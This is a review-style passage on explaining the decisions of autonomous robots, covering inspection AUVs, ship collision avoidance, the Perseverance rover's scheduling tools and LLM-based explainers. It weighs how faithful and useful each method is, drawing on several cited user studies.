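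*The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype that answers questions from a record of the agent's new beliefs, selected plans and actions. To explain an action, the program works backwards to the plan that contained it, then to the event and beliefs that led the agent to select that plan. If a belief came from a sensor, the program can trace it to that sensor. Each explanation stops after a step or two to avoid overwhelming the user, who can click on a belief to find out where it came from. A dictionary replaces code such as "enactRoute(route2, t2)" with "enact route2 with target t2".

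The researchers tried this on a program for an uncrewed aircraft that inspects offshore structures. The aircraft has to choose a route between the legs of an oil rig based on the wind and how much risk is acceptable. The program's developers thought the explanations would be useful to expert operators, but this feedback was informal. The prototype also could not answer "why not" questions.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) apply the same idea to nuclear inspection in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*. They imagine a wheeled rover that measures radiation in a store of low-level waste. On the way from waypoint A to waypoint B, its sensors indicate an obstacle, so it goes to C instead. The rover's software stores the sensor data, the resulting belief and the change of plan. If the operator asks why it changed course, it can answer that there seemed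 to be an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not hit obstacles. It could also show the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle.

An inspector might also ask, "Why can't you go to waypoint X?" The explainer would then have the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, and report which condition blocked it, in this case that X is too close to a storage drum. This would let an inspector test safety rules before the rover enters the store. Engineers could also prove mathematically that the same decision-making program obeys certain rules. However, the researchers had not yet built the architecture, and a dry run would probably require changes to the agent's software.

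The most careful recent version is *AgentSpeaX*, in which Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues derive explanations from what an agent did instead of from its general plans. This matters when a robot repeats an action. An AUV might surface three times in a day under the same plan, but for a different reason each time. The agent must therefore keep a timestamped record of its beliefs, the plans it started and the steps it carried out. The researchers designed the method so that missing information should make an explanation less detailed, but not false.

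Their system has gaps that matter for inspection. It does not yet fully handle plans triggered by a new belief, such as "leak detected, so surface". In the case study of a cleaning robot, the researchers also translated the execution record by hand.

Explicit reasons can be hard to follow. Dennis and Oren note that people may have to work through plans and subplans while keeping track of the agent's internal state. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) describes an agent that fetches its staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" contains six items, including the absence of a colleague with a coffee machine and a preference for the kitchen over a shop. His study with people found evidence that, in some situations, a full explanation was worse than none.

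### Upkeep, coverage and faithfulness

| Method | After a software update | What it can explain | How the reason can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's tree (MIRIAM) | An expert must review the tree | What the expert described, including "why not" | The expert misunderstands the software, or the tree is out of date |
| Surrogate model | Engineers must run new missions and retrain it | Behaviours and features in the training data | It predicts the wrong behaviour, or the right one for the wrong reason |
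| Record of rules or goals | New rules appear in the record, but may need new wording | Decisions that the explicit rules or goals make | A belief is false, or another part of the software caused the action |

The main argument for surrogates is that they are easy to maintain. Companies such as SeeByte keep adding behaviours for new customers, and the 2023 paper argues that a method should be easy to update without a deep understanding of the software. Retraining is quick, since the 10 simulated missions add up to less than four hours of running time and the tree took about 25 seconds to train. But someone still has to choose the features. If a new behaviour depends on the quality of the camera image, retraining a surrogate that lacks this feature will not teach it when the vehicle uses the behaviour.

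A surrogate also needs little data from the vehicle, since five simple features might fit into a few bytes. A full record of an agent's beliefs and plans would usually have to stay on board until recovery, and the vehicle would send only a coded reason ashore during the mission.

Coverage is weakest in emergencies, when explanations matter most. Leaks and failed sensors are rare, so ordinary missions provide few or no examples, and the 2023 model has no behaviour for surfacing in an emergency. Engineers can simulate faults, but only those they think of. An expert can describe a leak even if the videos don't show one. A record of rules covers even a rare emergency if an explicit rule handles it.

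Reading the rules is also the most faithful method, but it has limits. If a sonar program mistakes a shoal of fish for a wall, the record will correctly show that the vehicle turned because the program reported a wall. The operator also needs the sonar picture to see that there was no wall. Some software also has no single rule to report. The vessels in the river trial used a system that weighs several behaviours against one another, so a change of course could be a compromise between reaching a waypoint and avoiding an obstacle. A faithful record would have to include the weight given to each behaviour.

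For most inspection robots with explicit rules, the developer should probably have the software record its reason when it makes a decision, and have an expert choose the wording. A surrogate makes more sense when the supplier will not give the company writing the explanations access to its software, or when the robot learned its behaviour and has no readable rules. The screen should then mark the reason as an estimate, so that an operator deciding whether to ignore a rising AUV knows the reason did not come from the vehicle's own software.

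## Explaining a plan by comparing it with the alternatives

An explanation can be true without answering the operator's question. Suppose an AUV drops lines 7 and 8 of its survey, and the interface gives a low battery as the reason. The operator may have guessed that already. They want to know why the vehicle kept line 3, which covers bare seabed, and dropped line 8, which covers a pipeline joint. They need a contrastive explanation, an account of why the system chose one option rather than a named alternative.

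The same question can need different answers, depending on which alternative the person asking has in mind. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who reportedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. That explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anyone at all.

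To find out what people ask about plans, the researchers showed 15 participants videos of three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and the researchers classed about 90% of the total as contrastive. That figure depends on a generous definition, because in the largest group, 75 questions, participants asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out, a contrast that almost any "why" question implies. Participants asked why the plan used one action instead of another in only 35 questions.

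*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people. Questions about how a robot would handle difficult situations and make sure it behaved correctly were less common, but participants ranked them as the most important. An interface that only compares plans would leave some of these questions unanswered.

### What the planner has to keep

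If the planner compared complete plans, a program can answer "why not line 3?" by looking up the alternatives, provided that the planner saved separate scores for each one's safety, speed and cost. A total score shows that one plan beat another, but not whether it was safer, quicker or cheaper.

Many planners build one plan step by step and never form a complete alternative, so the program must plan again with the operator's suggestion included. To do this, it needs the planner's description of the robot and its possible actions, the goal, the limits, and the situation at the moment of the decision. It can't use the present situation instead, because the battery may have fallen from 40% when the AUV dropped the lines to 25% when the operator asks.

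A planner's saved path costs need little memory on the vehicle but can take minutes to send over a slow link. If a planner compares 100 paths on seven costs and stores each cost in four bytes, the full table is 2,800 bytes and would take almost five minutes to send at 80 bits per second. The costs of two paths would take less than six seconds. An AUV could therefore keep the full table on board and send only the two rows that the operator wants to compare.

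### From costs to a sentence

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, worked out the first approach for ship collision avoidance. Their planner generates candidate paths by changing the autopilot's intended course and speed. It simulates each path, predicts where the other ships will go, and adds up seven cost terms. These cover the risk of collision, compliance with the international collision rules, departures from the autopilot's course and speed, and changes from the vessel's previous behaviour.

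The planner picks the path with the lowest total:

$$\tau^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \phi(S,\tau), \qquad \phi(S,\tau) = \sum_{f \in F} f(S,\tau)$$

Here $S$ is the traffic situation, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of candidate paths, $F$ is the set of costs, and $\tau^*$ is the chosen path. "Argmin" means the option that gives the lowest value.

The explanation program then needs a path for comparison, $\tau'$. One is always the original course. The other comes from a category such as "turn to port", "reduce speed" or "stay closer to the original route". The program takes all the candidates in that category, $\mathcal{T}^{\text{alt}}$, and selects the cheapest:

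$$\tau^{\text{alt}} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}^{\text{alt}}} \phi(S,\tau)$$

This is fairer than comparing the chosen path with a port turn that would hit a rock. In the study, however, the researchers picked the categories by hand.

Next, the program finds the costs on which the chosen path does better:

$$F_{\text{exp}} = \{f \in F \mid f(S,\tau^*) < f(S,\tau')\}$$

It keeps the one with the largest advantage:

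$$f_{\text{exp}} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{f \in F_{\text{exp}}} \bigl[f(S,\tau^*) - f(S,\tau')\bigr]$$

All the differences in this set are negative, so the lowest is the largest reduction in cost. Finally, the program replaces the cost, which would mean little to a navigator, with a related value, such as the closest distance to the other ship or the number of the collision rule. It then inserts that value into a fixed sentence.

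Suppose a vessel turns to avoid a ferry, and only three costs matter.

| Cost | Chosen turn | Original course | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 9 | −7 |
| Rule compliance | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Deviation from the route | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | −5 |

The turn is better on collision risk and rule compliance. The difference is larger for collision risk, so the method reports that difference, perhaps as "passes 600 metres from the ferry instead of 150".

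The sentence leaves out the deviation, on which the chosen turn is worse, because the formula for $F_{\text{exp}}$ removes every cost that counts against the chosen path. An operator who must decide whether to overrule the system therefore sees only the arguments in its favour.

The sentence also doesn't show how close the decision was. If the original course's collision-risk cost had been 5, the totals would have been 5 and 6, and the method would still have reported collision risk. The choice also depends on how heavily engineers weight each cost. If they had tripled the weight on deviation, the turn in the table would have cost 11 and the planner would have kept to the original course. A navigator who disagrees with the turn may well disagree with that weighting, which the explanation leaves out.

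A better sentence would also state the main disadvantage, as in "passes 600 metres from the ferry instead of 150, but adds four minutes to the route". *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) developed such explanations for a mobile robot that has to balance aims such as keeping travel time short and not intruding on people. The ship planner already has all the numbers, so adding these explanations would take only a small change.

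The method still has an important advantage over a surrogate model. It uses the costs that decided the path, so it can't attribute the turn to an objective the planner doesn't have. This works only because the planner adds up separate costs that people can understand, whereas a neural network that outputs a rudder angle has no such costs to compare.

### Four officers and four encounters

Jose and colleagues tested the explanations with four experienced deck officers. Each watched recordings of four simulated encounters on a ferry route in calm conditions, two with one other vessel and two with several. The program simulated the traffic ahead to find when the planner would first leave the original course, so the display could show the proposed path, the original course, an alternative and the explanations before the manoeuvre began. The officers could pause and rewind before accepting or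 declining the proposal.

All four officers accepted the first two proposals, and three accepted the fourth. In the third encounter, with two vessels approaching head-on, three declined the proposal. They wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the collision rules. The planner could calculate the cost of such a manoeuvre, but not the effect of a radio call that might make it safe. The simulated vessels held a straight course regardless. Comparing the planner's paths could not have resolved the officers' objection, because their preferred option included a radio call, which the planner did not represent.

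The officers generally rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide. The researchers concluded that the explanations increased workload, but they inferred this from answers to a question about the officers' ability to react quickly and did not measure workload or reaction time.

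The officers' comments suggest that the value of an explanation depends on the traffic. One paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves, and one said that slowing down was rarely worth showing because navigators seldom do it to avoid a collision.

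Because the study had no condition without explanations, it can't show whether they changed any decisions. The encounters had no agreed right answers, so declining the third proposal might have been good judgement or a mistake. The researchers add that the ratings may partly reflect novelty. With four participants, the study is useful for improving the design, but testing whether such explanations improve supervision requires larger experiments with navigators.

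### Changing the plan to answer the question

A mission plan can contain dozens of actions in an order that matters, so there is rarely a ready list of alternatives. Krarup and colleagues therefore use the second approach, planning again. Their program turns the question into a constraint, adds it to the original planning problem and has the same planner solve the result. If $\Pi$ is the original problem and $\phi$ is the constraint, the new problem is

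$$\Pi' = \Pi \times \phi$$

Every plan that solves $\Pi'$ must also solve $\Pi$ and satisfy $\phi$. Let $\pi$ be the original plan, $\pi'$ the new one, and $M$ a plan's cost, such as its duration. If the planner always found the best plan, then

$$M(\pi') \geq M(\pi)$$

because a constraint can remove options but never add any. The difference, $M(\pi') - M(\pi)$, would be the price of the operator's suggestion.

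Their running example has two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, which must put two pallets on shelves. Tom prepares a shelf eight minutes into the plan, although Jerry doesn't unload the pallet there until the end. Someone might ask why Tom doesn't do this at least eight minutes later. The program adds a condition that becomes true only at minute 16, makes the shelf preparation depend on it, and adds the late preparation to the goals.

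In the new plan, Tom prepares the shelf at minute 17. But Jerry then has to wait because Tom is in the way, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later than in the original plan. The new plan also shows that Tom has nothing else useful to do in the meantime. The user can accept the original plan or add another constraint, for example that Tom must wait somewhere else.

For the AUV, the question about line 8 would become a requirement to survey it. The new plan might drop line 3 to make this possible, but leave the vehicle with 6% of its battery at the recovery point instead of 15%. The operator could then decide whether surveying the joint was worth the risk. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of robot explanation, notes that turning questions into constraints is meant to work in any domain. However, the operator can only ask questions in terms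 that the planner's model includes. If the model has lines and battery levels but no pipeline joints, the operator has to know that the joint is on line 8.

Krarup and colleagues tested the speed of the method on standard planning problems about space station crews, lifts and stacking crates. They generated 840 constrained problems at random. For every original problem, the median increase in planning time was less than four seconds. However, one question added 117 seconds, and another saved 245 seconds because the constraint steered the planner away from a difficult part of the search.

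The planner found no answer to 86 of the 840 questions in the time allowed, usually three minutes. Thirty of these failures were among the 120 questions about removing an action from the plan, the most common kind people had asked. Some of those actions may have been essential, but the planner didn't prove that. An interface should therefore distinguish "no other plan exists" from "no other plan found in three minutes", because an operator could easily mistake the second for the first.

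Some of the random questions led to better plans. In one crate problem, the new plan was about a third shorter than the original. In practice, planners often return a workable plan because finding the best one would take too long. An operator's "why not?" can therefore show that a plan is weak, and it may be better to adopt the alternative than to defend the original.

The researchers also had 20 volunteers explore the warehouse plan. Half saw the old and new plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and half saw them without highlighting. The first group asked more questions, 5.1 on average compared with 3.7, and gave a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3. This is evidence for highlighting differences, but it doesn't show that alternative plans help, because both groups received them. The study also didn't test whether people understood the plan. Its statistical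 test appears to treat each answer as independent, although every volunteer gave several, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

Several volunteers wanted the logic behind an action, and one wanted the explanation as a sentence. A second plan shows that the delivery would be late, but the user still has to notice that Tom is blocking the shelf. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) addresses this by identifying how two plans differ, classifying the plans by qualities such as length and safety, and building a narrative from the differences. A language model could also write the narrative.

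Krarup and colleagues report no operational use of their framework, but they describe an earlier project that used a planner to automate drilling. Users' questions changed over the course of that project. At first, they mostly asked how the planner's model worked, to check that it was right. Once they trusted the model, they asked more about particular actions and alternatives. An offshore company might likewise need general explanations during trials and contrastive ones later. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies replanning to systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous change. An AUV is one such system, since it switches between behaviours while its battery drains.

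### Teams of robots

With several robots, changing one assignment can affect the whole schedule. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lets an operator ask why a particular robot isn't doing a particular task. The program makes that assignment, then recalculates the schedule and the routes. If the new plan is impossible, the program gives the cause, such as a robot without the right equipment. Otherwise, it lists the changes in assignments and any differences in time of more than 10%.

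Unlike the ship method, this one allows for the possibility that the original plan is wrong because someone entered incorrect data. In one example, the system assigns a debris-clearing job to an ambulance, and the user asks about using a dump truck instead. The explanation shows that the truck would lengthen the mission from 45.55 to 63.4 minutes, and lists the speeds as 40 metres per second for the ambulance and 4 for the truck. A user who knows that the ambulance's true speed is 8 metres per second can see that the plan is based on a typing error.

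The researchers tested the program with 22 people in simulated emergencies, each with four robots and seven tasks. Four of the six scenarios contained five errors in the data. Participants who used CE-MRS corrected 62.7% of the errors, compared with 29.5% for those who used an earlier method that explained plans in tables. They also made fewer unnecessary changes, with an average of 1.33 compared with 5.24.

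Part of this gain may come from showing participants the input data rather than from comparing plans. CE-MRS printed the robots' abilities and the tasks' requirements, which were the numbers participants had to check. The earlier method didn't, and it returned only an error message when the suggested assignment was impossible. A plain table of the input data might have helped the group using that method considerably.

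The explanations did not help people judge whether the final plan was correct. After making their corrections, participants were right about this only 18.2% of the time with CE-MRS and 22.7% with the earlier method. They often believed they had fixed everything when errors remained in the data. This would be a serious problem in the offshore emergency described earlier, where an operator who has found two errors might send out the robot team with a third still in the plan. Schneider and colleagues did not test the system in the field, but they call for longer studies there.

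### Explaining the Perseverance rover's schedule

The clearest case of operational use is NASA's Mars rover Perseverance. Its planning team on Earth uses a scheduler called Copilot and a tool called Crosscheck, which explains why Copilot left an activity out. Each explanation implicitly compares Copilot's schedule with one that includes the activity. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes how Crosscheck finds what kept the activity out of the schedule.

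Copilot places activities in order of priority and never moves one it has placed. Crosscheck first finds the point in this order where the missing activity no longer fits. It repeatedly halves the list and reruns the scheduler, which takes about six runs for an activity in 40th place. The team then knows that changing lower-priority activities won't help.

It then looks for the conflict. Each constraint $c$ allows the activity at certain times, $V_c$. The activity can go into the schedule only if all its constraints share a long enough period. If they don't, Crosscheck searches for the smallest set of constraints $K$ with no such period in common:

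$$\bigcap_{c \in K} V_c = \varnothing$$

The method looks for conflicts by checking single constraints first, then pairs, then groups of three. Suppose the rover must take a photograph between 13:00 and 14:00, but only after a drive that ends at 14:10. Each constraint can be met on its own, but not both together. The team can allow a later photograph or move the drive. In realistic plans, the researchers never needed a set of more than three constraints.

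An activity that passes this test may still fail because of limits on power, heating or the rover's sleep. An energy shortage may have no single cause, so Crosscheck lists the earlier activities by how much energy they used. The 2020 version mistakenly included activities from before the battery was last full, which could not have caused the shortage.

The developers tested Crosscheck in weekly sessions with the people who would use it. They report that users could usually tell from the tool's short notes what to change, but they give no success rate. Some terms confused people without a scheduling background, and new users needed training.

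Crosscheck then went into daily use. By March 2021, the rover team was using it with Copilot to schedule the rover's waking, sleeping and heating, according to *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021). In October 2023, the team handed more control to a planner on the rover, which can change the schedule during the day. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that this planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) still lists Crosscheck among the tools on Earth.

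This record shows that a team can fit explanations into demanding daily work, but it is unclear how much Crosscheck contributed. Nobody has published a comparison with planning done without Crosscheck, and more than 150 staff also completed training before the onboard planner took over.

The rover's operators also learned that a planner may make a choice for reasons unrelated to the plan's quality. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, write that people expected the planner to time activities to save energy, and its choices could surprise them. In about nine cases out of ten, it starts an activity as early as the team has allowed, even if a later start would use less energy. If an operator asks why the rover didn't wait, the true answer is that the planner tends to start activities early. A program that searched for an advantage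 of the early start could probably find one, but that advantage would not be why the planner started early. Hazelrig and colleagues recommend showing users this kind of bias so that they can work with it.

The rover's onboard planner can also produce a schedule on Mars that differs greatly from the one Crosscheck explained on Earth, so the team uses data from the rover to reconstruct what it actually did. An AUV company would face the same problem if it kept a copy of the vehicle's planner ashore to answer "why not?" questions without using the acoustic link. Before answering, operators should run the copy from the vehicle's last reported state and check that it produces the plan the vehicle is following. If the plans differ, the data may be too old or incomplete, and any comparison would explain a decision that the AUV never made.

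## Language models that explain robots

MIRIAM and the ship planner give their reasons in fixed sentences, so a person has to write a sentence for every kind of answer. A large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, can write a new answer to almost any question an operator types. It produces likely wording based on patterns in enormous amounts of text, so it can also write plausible reasons unrelated to what the robot did.

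### From the robot's records to an answer

Suppose the operator of the rising AUV types, "Why is it coming up?" The table shows how a typical explainer would handle the question and where errors could enter.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Software gathers the AUV's latest state, its log and its manual | A leak alarm never reached shore |
| Select | A search program picks the entries that seem relevant | It finds the entries about surfacing but misses one about humidity in the hull |
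| Ask | Software combines instructions, the selected entries and the question into one text, called the prompt | "It" could mean either of two vehicles |
| Write | The language model produces an answer | The answer contains a made-up number, omits an alarm or joins two facts with a false "because" |

The selection step often searches by meaning. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* describes a system that stores a robot's logs in a vector database, which represents entries with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. A search for "coming up" can then find an entry that says "go to surface". But it may miss an entry such as "hull humidity 85%", which may resemble neither phrase but could be the first sign of a leak.

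Invented details are probably the easiest errors to catch, because a program can search the robot's records for any number in the answer. Omissions are harder to catch, since an explanation such as "Surfacing for a satellite fix, position error 31 metres" might be accurate and still leave out a leak alarm. An explanation can also give the wrong cause even when every event it mentions happened. If the position error passed its limit just before the leak alarm went off, a language model might attribute the ascent to the position error when the leak alarm triggered it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models that diagnose faults in cloud computing, lists unsupported causal links, events in the wrong order and anchoring (sticking to an early guess) among the models' reasoning failures.

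Fluent wording makes these errors hard to notice. When a value is missing, a fixed template leaves a blank that the operator can see, but a language model can make up a value and state it as fluently as the rest of the explanation.

*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested a language model's explanations of moves made by simulated search-and-rescue robots. Some robots cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. In one of three groups of test cases, both strategies would have produced the same move. When the model received the path through a decision tree trained to imitate the robot, it correctly identified the explore-first strategy in 18 of 20 such cases. When it received only examples of earlier moves, or only the current situation, it was never right. Its explanations treated the robot as one that cleared rubble immediately,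 apparently because one would expect a rescue robot to do so.

Forty people compared pairs of explanations. Half of the explanations based on earlier moves contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning, but participants liked them no less than the others. Either people didn't notice the errors or they didn't mind them. In a test with 10 people, participants often made the same assumption about the robots as the language model. An operator could find a wrong explanation convincing because it matches what they already expected.

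Language models can give more useful explanations when they have better input, such as a decision tree that approximates the robot's policy. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) extended the work to three simulated environments and four language models. They found that people predicted a robot's next actions more accurately when they had explanations based on the decision tree. However, because the tree only approximates the policy, a language model can describe the tree perfectly and still give the operator the wrong reason for the robot's action.

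### The Heriot-Watt study of 2024

In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) at Heriot-Watt University tried language models on marine robots. The models are now several generations old. The researchers simulated three kinds of mission. In the first, a USV surveyed an area and avoided obstacles. In the second, an AUV circled a set of points until it received orders to start a survey. In the third, two vessels also had to avoid each other. The researchers recorded the active behaviour and the parts of the vehicle's state that affected it.

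The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo write questions and explanations for these records. This produced 8,051 examples, of which 1,151 were causal ("why"), 3,450 counterfactual ("what if") and 3,450 contrastive ("why not"). They used the examples to train three smaller models, Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The paper reports no expert check of GPT-3.5's explanations, so the smaller models may have learned its mistakes.

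After training, all three models scored about 0.98 for semantic accuracy and between 0.88 and 0.90 for semantic precision. Precision is

$$\text{Prec} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

where $TP$ is the number of places, states and behaviours in the explanation that match the vehicle's record, and $FP$ is the number that don't. A precision of 0.88 therefore means that roughly one reference in eight was wrong. Accuracy also gives credit for words that refer to none of these things, which helps to explain why it is higher.

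Neither score measures whether the stated reason is correct. Suppose a vessel called Alpha has visited all its waypoints and is returning northwest to its starting point, with obstacle A very far away. The sentence "Alpha is heading northwest to its starting point because obstacle A is very far away" would get full marks for precision because each detail is correct, even though the obstacle's distance is not why Alpha is returning.

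The paper's own illustration has a subtler problem. Its causal explanation attributes Alpha's return to the end of the survey, but its contrastive explanation for the same moment gives two possible triggers, finishing the waypoints or receiving a command to return immediately. The vehicle data provided with the example show that the return is active, but not which event triggered it. The causal explanation may well be right, but an operator couldn't confirm it from those data.

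Other results also suggest that the scores are a poor measure of an explanation's quality. Falcon had the highest precision after training, but its answers were wordy and it did worse than the other models on counterfactual and contrastive explanations. Mistral already scored 0.98 and 0.88 before training, with only two examples in its prompt. Training mostly brought its wording closer to GPT-3.5's, raising a standard measure of overlapping phrases from 0.19 to 0.52.

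A better test would use faults with known causes and keep those causes from the model. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) does this for cloud service failures. The incident summaries given to the models omit any sentence that would reveal the cause, and the engineers' own accounts of the cause serve as the correct answers. An AUV company could similarly simulate a leak, hide the software's recorded reason for surfacing, and count how often the language model identifies the leak.

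### What the 21 participants understood and preferred

Gavriilidis and colleagues also recruited 21 people from robotics companies and universities, 18 of whom were familiar with autonomous vehicles. Participants watched videos of simulated missions with each style of explanation and answered questions about what happened. Each question had three options, so guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

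| Questions about | Causal | Contrastive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 76% | 70% | 60% |
| The vessel's internal state | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Places and nearby objects | 47% | 78% | 77% |
| The vessel's decisions | 100% | 76% | 55% |

Participants did better than guessing overall with all three styles, but this is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because no group watched the videos without explanations and people could have worked out some answers from the videos alone. The comparison between styles is also uncertain because the causal explanations appeared automatically as captions, while participants had to choose a question to see the others. Choosing questions may have made participants look more closely at the map, which might explain their better answers about places.

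In a separate test, participants chose the written explanation that best conveyed the vessel's situation. They preferred an expert's template 70% of the time and the language model's text 15% of the time, and most of the remaining answers favoured both equally. But two of the three explanations were templates, so people choosing one at random would have picked a template two-thirds of the time. Templates received 82% of the answers that favoured one kind, so the preference is probably real but smaller than the 70% and 15% figures suggest.

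### Assistants for diagnosing underwater faults

Newer systems use language models to help operators find out what is wrong with a vehicle. Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics*, built one called AURA, also at Heriot-Watt. AURA compares the vehicle with a digital twin, a simulated copy that receives the same commands. It expresses how unusual the vehicle's state is as a single number:

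$$MD^2 = (x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $\mu$ is the expected state, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each reading normally varies and how the readings vary together. A heading error of two degrees adds little to the total if the heading often varies by three degrees, but a lot if it normally varies by a tenth of a degree. This statistical test, rather than a language model, triggers alerts.

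In AURA, a small language model describes the deviation in words after an alert. A larger one then searches sources such as manuals and engineering forums, suggests causes, and discusses them with the operator, who makes the final diagnosis. AURA stores the confirmed diagnosis and retrieves it when a similar fault occurs. For example, its first description of a compass fault might only give the expected and actual headings. Once an operator has confirmed one case of magnetic interference, the next description could suggest interference from a nearby metal structure.

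The researchers tested AURA on a BlueROV2, a small vehicle on a cable, in a water tank. They pushed the vehicle or held it back while it tried to stay in position, change depth or turn. They ran five trials for each of the three classes of fault, first with an empty memory and then with five stored cases. With the stored cases, an expert's average rating of how specific the descriptions were rose from 2.7 to 4.8 out of 5, and the average length of a conversation fell from 6.2 turns to 1.8.

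These results show faster agreement, but not necessarily more accurate diagnoses. A conversation ended once the operator was more than 90% confident in a cause that they and AURA agreed on. Only one expert gave the ratings, and the new faults came from the same classes as the stored ones. A harder test would include a failing thruster that looks like a snagged cable, to see whether a stored cable case misleads the operator. The researchers have yet to run field trials or compare AURA with ordinary fault detection. Using AURA from shore would also be difficult with an untethered AUV, because an acoustic link can't carry the steady telemetry that AURA needs for its comparison.

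Niamh Ellis, one of AURA's developers, then led work on a broader system. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses separate language models to judge whether a vehicle can do a mission, plan the mission, carry it out and diagnose faults. The models get their facts from an ontology, a structured store of information about vehicles, missions and the equipment each mission requires. The researchers tested the first three jobs in simulation but did not test fault diagnosis.

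The mission checks show how a language model can give a confident wrong answer. The researchers asked models whether a vehicle could inspect a structure and test its anodes, the metal blocks that protect it from corrosion. One version of the vehicle had no manipulator arm, so it could do only the inspection. Without the ontology's list of mission requirements, the models often judged this vehicle fully capable. Even when they correctly judged it partly capable, they named the wrong missing component. GPT-OSS, a downloadable OpenAI model, was right in 40% of runs without the list and in all runs with it.

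More information did not always help. For the fully equipped vehicle, adding the list reduced Llama 3's correct verdicts from 100% to 60% and Qwen2.5's from 60% to 20%. Each setup was run only five times, so these percentages could easily change in a larger test. Even so, a company has good reason to test the model it plans to use instead of assuming that better data will fix its errors.

Celi and colleagues propose a more limited role for language models, based on their experience of sea trials rather than an experiment. They argue that language models belong mainly in a layer that advises the operator, while conventional software handles control, navigation and mission execution. They consider fault diagnosis the most promising use. A language model could put events from several logs in order, pick out important changes and rank possible causes.

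Yet they also list causal and temporal reasoning among language models' weaknesses, and fault diagnosis depends heavily on both. It may be safer to have ordinary software sort the events by time and let the language model summarise the result. Celi and colleagues suggest judging such assistants by how long operators take to reach a diagnosis, their workload and the quality of the support. The time measure should count only correct diagnoses, since an assistant could easily shorten diagnosis by persuading operators of the wrong cause.

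They also suggest running language models on the vehicle to choose which information to transmit. This could make good use of a slow link, but an operator could not tell if the model left out an alarm. Fixed rules should therefore still decide which alarms the vehicle always sends.

### Checking answers against the planner

The most detailed test of safeguards comes from space research. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for scientists planning a simulated Moon rover's work. A conventional planner chooses where the rover drills and which route it takes within a 24-hour limit. The language model explains the result and can rerun the planner under different conditions, but it can't override the planner's decisions. For example, if a scientist asks for the drill sites in another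 order, the planner might return a route that takes 24.45 hours, and the assistant can report that this is over the limit.

The researchers asked four versions of the assistant 115 questions, four times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the answers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the factual claims in those answers the planner's results or other source material supported.

| What the language model received | Supported claims |
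|---|---|
| The question only | 26.7% |
| The question and instructions, including a rule to state only traceable facts | 56.1% |
| The same, plus tools for running the planner | 72.6% |
| The same, plus mission documents, the planner's code and saved results | 90.9% |

The instructions helped, but the model also needed access to the facts. Even the full version left about one claim in eleven unsupported, and the operator could not tell which one from the wording.

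The invented claims could be specific. Asked how much time was left under the 24-hour limit, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 3.85 hours. In a second round of tests, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers and added that one part of the route contributed 1.4 hours of this margin, a figure none of the tools had produced. An automatic check could catch that number by comparing it with the planner's output.

The assistant was consistent when asked for a single figure or a new plan, but it gave inconsistent explanations when asked questions such as "why does the path do Y?" When the researchers asked in several ways how the planner weighs the amount of ice against uncertainty, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes wrongly described uncertainty as a tiebreaker. The failures concerned features that were in the planner's code but that the retrieved documents did not explain. A company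 that wants reliable answers to "why" questions therefore needs to document how its autonomy software makes decisions, as well as give the language model access to the results.

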